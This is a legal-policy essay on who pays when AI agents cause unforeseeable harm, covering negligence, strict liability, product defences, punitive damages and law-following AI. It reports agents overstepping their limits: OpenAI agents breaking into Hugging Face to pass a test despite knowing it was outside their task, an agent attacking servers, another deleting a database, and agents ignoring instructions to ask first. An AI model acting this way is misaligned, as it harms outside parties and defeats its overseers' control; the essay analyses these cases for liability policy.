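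The group discussed several ways to narrow the rule, such as applying it only to high-risk uses, capping damages, or ending liability after one or two steps in the chain of harm. A one-step limit would probably compensate Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but not the people who later suffered identity theft. Their claim seems stronger than Z's, since they had less chance to protect themselves.

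### How far published incidents make harm foreseeable

Two months after the Singapore paper came out in May 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, which is much like breaking into Z to get a place in a class. It is now considerably harder to call such an escalation unforeseeable.

Blycha and colleagues argue that because there are public reports of agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible damage, a deployer knows or ought to know that its own agent might do the same. They say an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse the deployer, since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Similarly, some members of the Singapore group reasoned that anyone who chooses to give an agent a web browser accepts the risk of surprises.

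California's lawsuit relies on the same idea, although its claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also pointed out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In August, OpenAI wrote that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports.

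OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it hardly suggests the problem was unforeseeable.

The argument is convincing for a developer that tests how well its agents can hack, but weaker for a florist whose agent answers email. She may have read about Hugging Face, and Blycha and colleagues note that Australian law treats a risk as foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful. But she is liable only if she was careless, and she can do little except give the agent few permissions and keep a way to switch it off. Blycha and colleagues would expect roughly that of any responsible company director.

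"Agents do unexpected things" does not describe a specific kind of harm, and the Singapore group thought foreseeability would remain a problem until somebody identified one. Each published incident adds one kind to the list of harms that deployers can foresee, such as deleted databases after PocketOS and break-ins after Hugging Face, but they still won't foresee the next new kind.

Developers may also face less liability under English law. *AI liability clarified?* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses. But a firm that builds an application for a known setting may owe a duty of care there.

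Relying on published incidents also gives firms more reason to keep quiet about them, and the florist can't learn from incidents that firms don't disclose. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly.

### What strict liability can do about a harm nobody pictured

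A firm can know that accidents will happen without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose a firm has 200 agents, and its records show that each year about one agent in 100 causes a loss of a kind nobody had thought of. If these losses average $200,000, they cost outsiders about $400,000 a year, or $2,000 per agent.

If courts call all these losses unforeseeable, the firm pays nothing under a negligence rule. Under a strict liability rule that covers unforeseeable harm, it pays the full $400,000, so it can save money by taking the steps in the table one after another.

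| Step | Yearly cost to the firm | Expected harm avoided | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire 50 agents that each earn only $1,500 | $75,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Limit what the other 150 can reach, which halves the average loss | $90,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Let the agents attempt odd jobs in a copy of the firm's systems, which reveals a fifth of the failures in time to fix them | $25,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

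The firm also compensates the victims of the remaining $120,000 of harm.

Strict liability gives the firm every reason to choose safeguards well, but doesn't help it work out which one to buy. With another $20,000, the firm could install a filter against malicious instructions or require a second approval for deletions. It doesn't know which kind of accident will come next.

Negligence cases sometimes reveal how a harm could have been prevented, because a claimant who has to prove fault looks for the precaution that the defendant skipped. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls in this way. Claimants have less reason to investigate under strict liability, since they can win without finding out what went wrong.

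The example also depends on the firm's records, which don't exist for a new kind of agent. A developer that sincerely believes there is no chance of disaster will spend nothing to prevent one, whatever the liability rule.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Using explosives is the standard American example of an activity that brings strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil adds the example of keeping a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand, and would treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way.

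Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use. A booking assistant that ordinary consumers buy would fail both tests. Training a model that can design pathogens is more likely to qualify, but Ramakrishnan expects such abilities to become common. Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them.

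The word "foreseeable" in that definition is a serious obstacle. Courts usually limit strict liability to the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because this was not the kind of harm, such as damage from flying rock or shock waves, that makes blasting dangerous.

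English law has a similar limit. Some members of the Singapore group compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine and the reservoir's owners had to pay without proof of fault. Others doubted that an agent is a dangerous thing of that sort. Even if it is, the *Rylands* rule covers only foreseeable kinds of damage, as the House of Lords held in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). The water company lost that case because nobody at the time could have expected the tannery's solvent to seep into its distant well. Existing strict liability therefore tends to exclude the same unforeseeable harm that negligence does.

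A legislature could extend liability to harm that no one could have foreseen. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the institute's strict liability bill, which declares the development of leading AI models ultra-hazardous when it leads to catastrophe. Under the bill, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that its model acted on its own or unexpectedly.

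The bill would apply only to harms involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. Neither the break-in at Z nor the one at Hugging Face caused nearly that much harm. The bill would also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold may miss some dangerous models.

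These limits address the objection that liability would be open-ended, but they leave most victims of unforeseeable harm under current law. They also create an oddly abrupt threshold, since a developer may owe nothing if its model unforeseeably destroys $900 million of property but owes the full amount if it destroys $1 billion.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

To use the undiscoverable-defect defence in the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must prove that the defect couldn't have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The relevant period lasts as long as the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating its agent can't rely on the state of knowledge at launch.

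Courts disagreed about an earlier version of this defence in cases about infected blood. In 1999 a Dutch court accepted it for blood that carried HIV, because no test could have detected the virus so soon after the donor's infection. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge rejected it for hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some bags carried the virus, and the judge held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can tell which bags are infected.

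AI agents look a lot like the blood, because developers know that their models sometimes break rules to finish a task but can't find the flaw by inspecting a model. Under the English reasoning, the defence would fail for the kinds of misbehaviour already described in published research. Under the Dutch reasoning, it might succeed for nearly any flaw that good testing had missed. EU countries may remove the defence, within limits. There is a good case for doing so for AI agents, because the defence excuses manufacturers in exactly the cases where strict liability would add most to negligence.

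### Punitive damages for near-disasters

Some disasters are easy to picture but would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes letting people sue AI companies for "nearly catastrophic" disasters. If an agent caused a modest loss in a way that showed it could have caused an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger, uninsurable risk.

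Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected annual harm is $100,000 from the accident and $10 million from the disaster. But a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from the disaster is only $500,000, which is $9.5 million less than the expected harm. A court can make up the difference by adding $950 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, since a 1% chance of paying $950 million is an expected loss of $9.5 million. The developer can afford to pay those damages, so they give it a reason to take the whole risk into account.

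This is ingenious, but it requires a court to quantify a disaster that has never happened. The award would also be 95 times the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness.

The scheme also depends on small accidents and large ones having the same cause. A developer might find a cheap way to stop the $10 million accidents without touching the cause of the disaster, and it would escape the punitive damages while the larger risk remained. If no smaller accident comes before the disaster, the punitive damages would come too late to prevent it.

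*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives liability the central role, whereas Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

### The case against strict liability for surprises

In a 2026 paper, Weil argued that negligence can't deal with behaviour that scientists can't predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. One judge in *Bolton v Stone* remarked that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

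Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

This is a good reply when the remaining risk was large and the developer knew about it. It doesn't help when releasing the agent was sensible given what everyone knew, but the agent went wrong anyway. A jury is also unlikely to call a florist careless for using a popular product.

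A more practical objection is that strict liability can discourage useful services when the developer can't charge for all their benefits. For example, a model might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The developer earns 10 cents per answer, each answer is worth another $2 to the user, and the expected harm is 30 cents. Under strict liability, the developer loses 20 cents per answer and trains the model to refuse, although people are better off with the answers. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable for the harm, so it would let the model keep answering. A subsidy could restore the incentive, but Ramakrishnan points out that it would have to reward particular abilities in particular situations, which few governments could manage.

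Firms also find it hard to insure against a risk that they can't describe. California's courts have refused to hold manufacturers of non-defective components liable for defects in other firms' finished products, partly because insurance for such unknowable risks may not exist. A cap on damages would make these risks easier to insure, but victims would bear any losses above the cap.

Strict liability is weak at deterring firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, and this problem is most serious for the largest losses. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The more profitable release would do $5 trillion of damage, and the safer one $1 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule might, because the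 developer could hope to persuade a jury that it took care. A government backstop could pay more of the victims but wouldn't change the developer's choice.

An order to pay needn't express blame, so holding a firm liable when it did everything right needn't mean blaming it unfairly. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack, and the judge reasoned that if the machine was profitable, its owner ought to pay for the damage. The same reasoning fits an agent that saves its deployer a salary, but it fits less well if the deployer is a charity that gives the benefits away.

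### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody could be blamed for some of the harms caused by machines that learn. He holds that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. A programmer who writes every rule of an ordinary machine can do both, but a machine that learns changes its own rules as it works. Matthias describes a lift that learns from traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive stuck for half an hour, at considerable cost to the executive's business. The manufacturer didn't choose that behaviour and couldn't have predicted it, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

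One reply is that somebody chose to install a lift that learns. A person who releases something they know is unpredictable controls the decision to release it, even if they control nothing afterwards. DeBardeleben similarly objects to saying that the model in the Hugging Face breach "went rogue", since it was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it.

Another reply, from Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), is that blame is only one form of responsibility. A firm that doesn't deserve blame can still owe an explanation, a repair or a payment. Strict liability works on this basis, so the responsibility gap is mainly a problem for fault-based law and for punishment.

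John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that people who suffer a serious harm often want somebody punished, and that compensation may not satisfy them. If no human deserves punishment, the public may stay angry or find a scapegoat, such as the employee who clicked "approve". This seems a real danger with AI agents, and it is a reason to keep the duty to pay compensation separate from criminal guilt.

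None of these replies makes the lift itself work any better.

### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents themselves legal duties. They argue that, at least where the stakes are high, agents should refuse to break important laws even when their principals tell them to. The agents would have no legal rights, so they wouldn't become legal persons. Nobody would need to translate statutes into computer code, because today's models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

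"AI henchmen" are agents that serve their principals loyally and break the law whenever that benefits them. Liability alone doesn't prevent this. If a firm has to pay for its agent's wrongs, an effective henchman avoids those that victims are likely to detect and trace to the firm, but it may still commit the others.

Besides the problems of proof and of firms that can't pay, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that immunity often protects governments from lawsuits. They therefore most strongly favor testing agents before governments use them, and allowing deployment only if the agents reach a minimum score. They are less sure about applying this to private firms, because a full approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

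A general rule is appealing as a way to deal with unforeseeable harm because it can cover cases nobody imagined. Y didn't need to foresee a maintenance outage at midnight to want an agent that never breaks into servers.

But an agent may not follow the rules it is given. Alice had told her agent to ask first, and it didn't. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and did it anyway. The proposal requires training agents to obey the law even when breaking it is the easiest way to finish the job, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

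It also does nothing about harm that is legal. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably broke no criminal law, and petrol stations generally break none when their agents keep prices high without an agreement.

Where the law does forbid the act, the proposal could make liability work better. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts might treat the use of a henchman as a breach of the duty of care in itself. A victim like Z would still have to prove that Y owed it a duty, but not that Y should have expected a break-in. Z could ask whether Y had checked what its agent does when the quickest way to finish a task is illegal.
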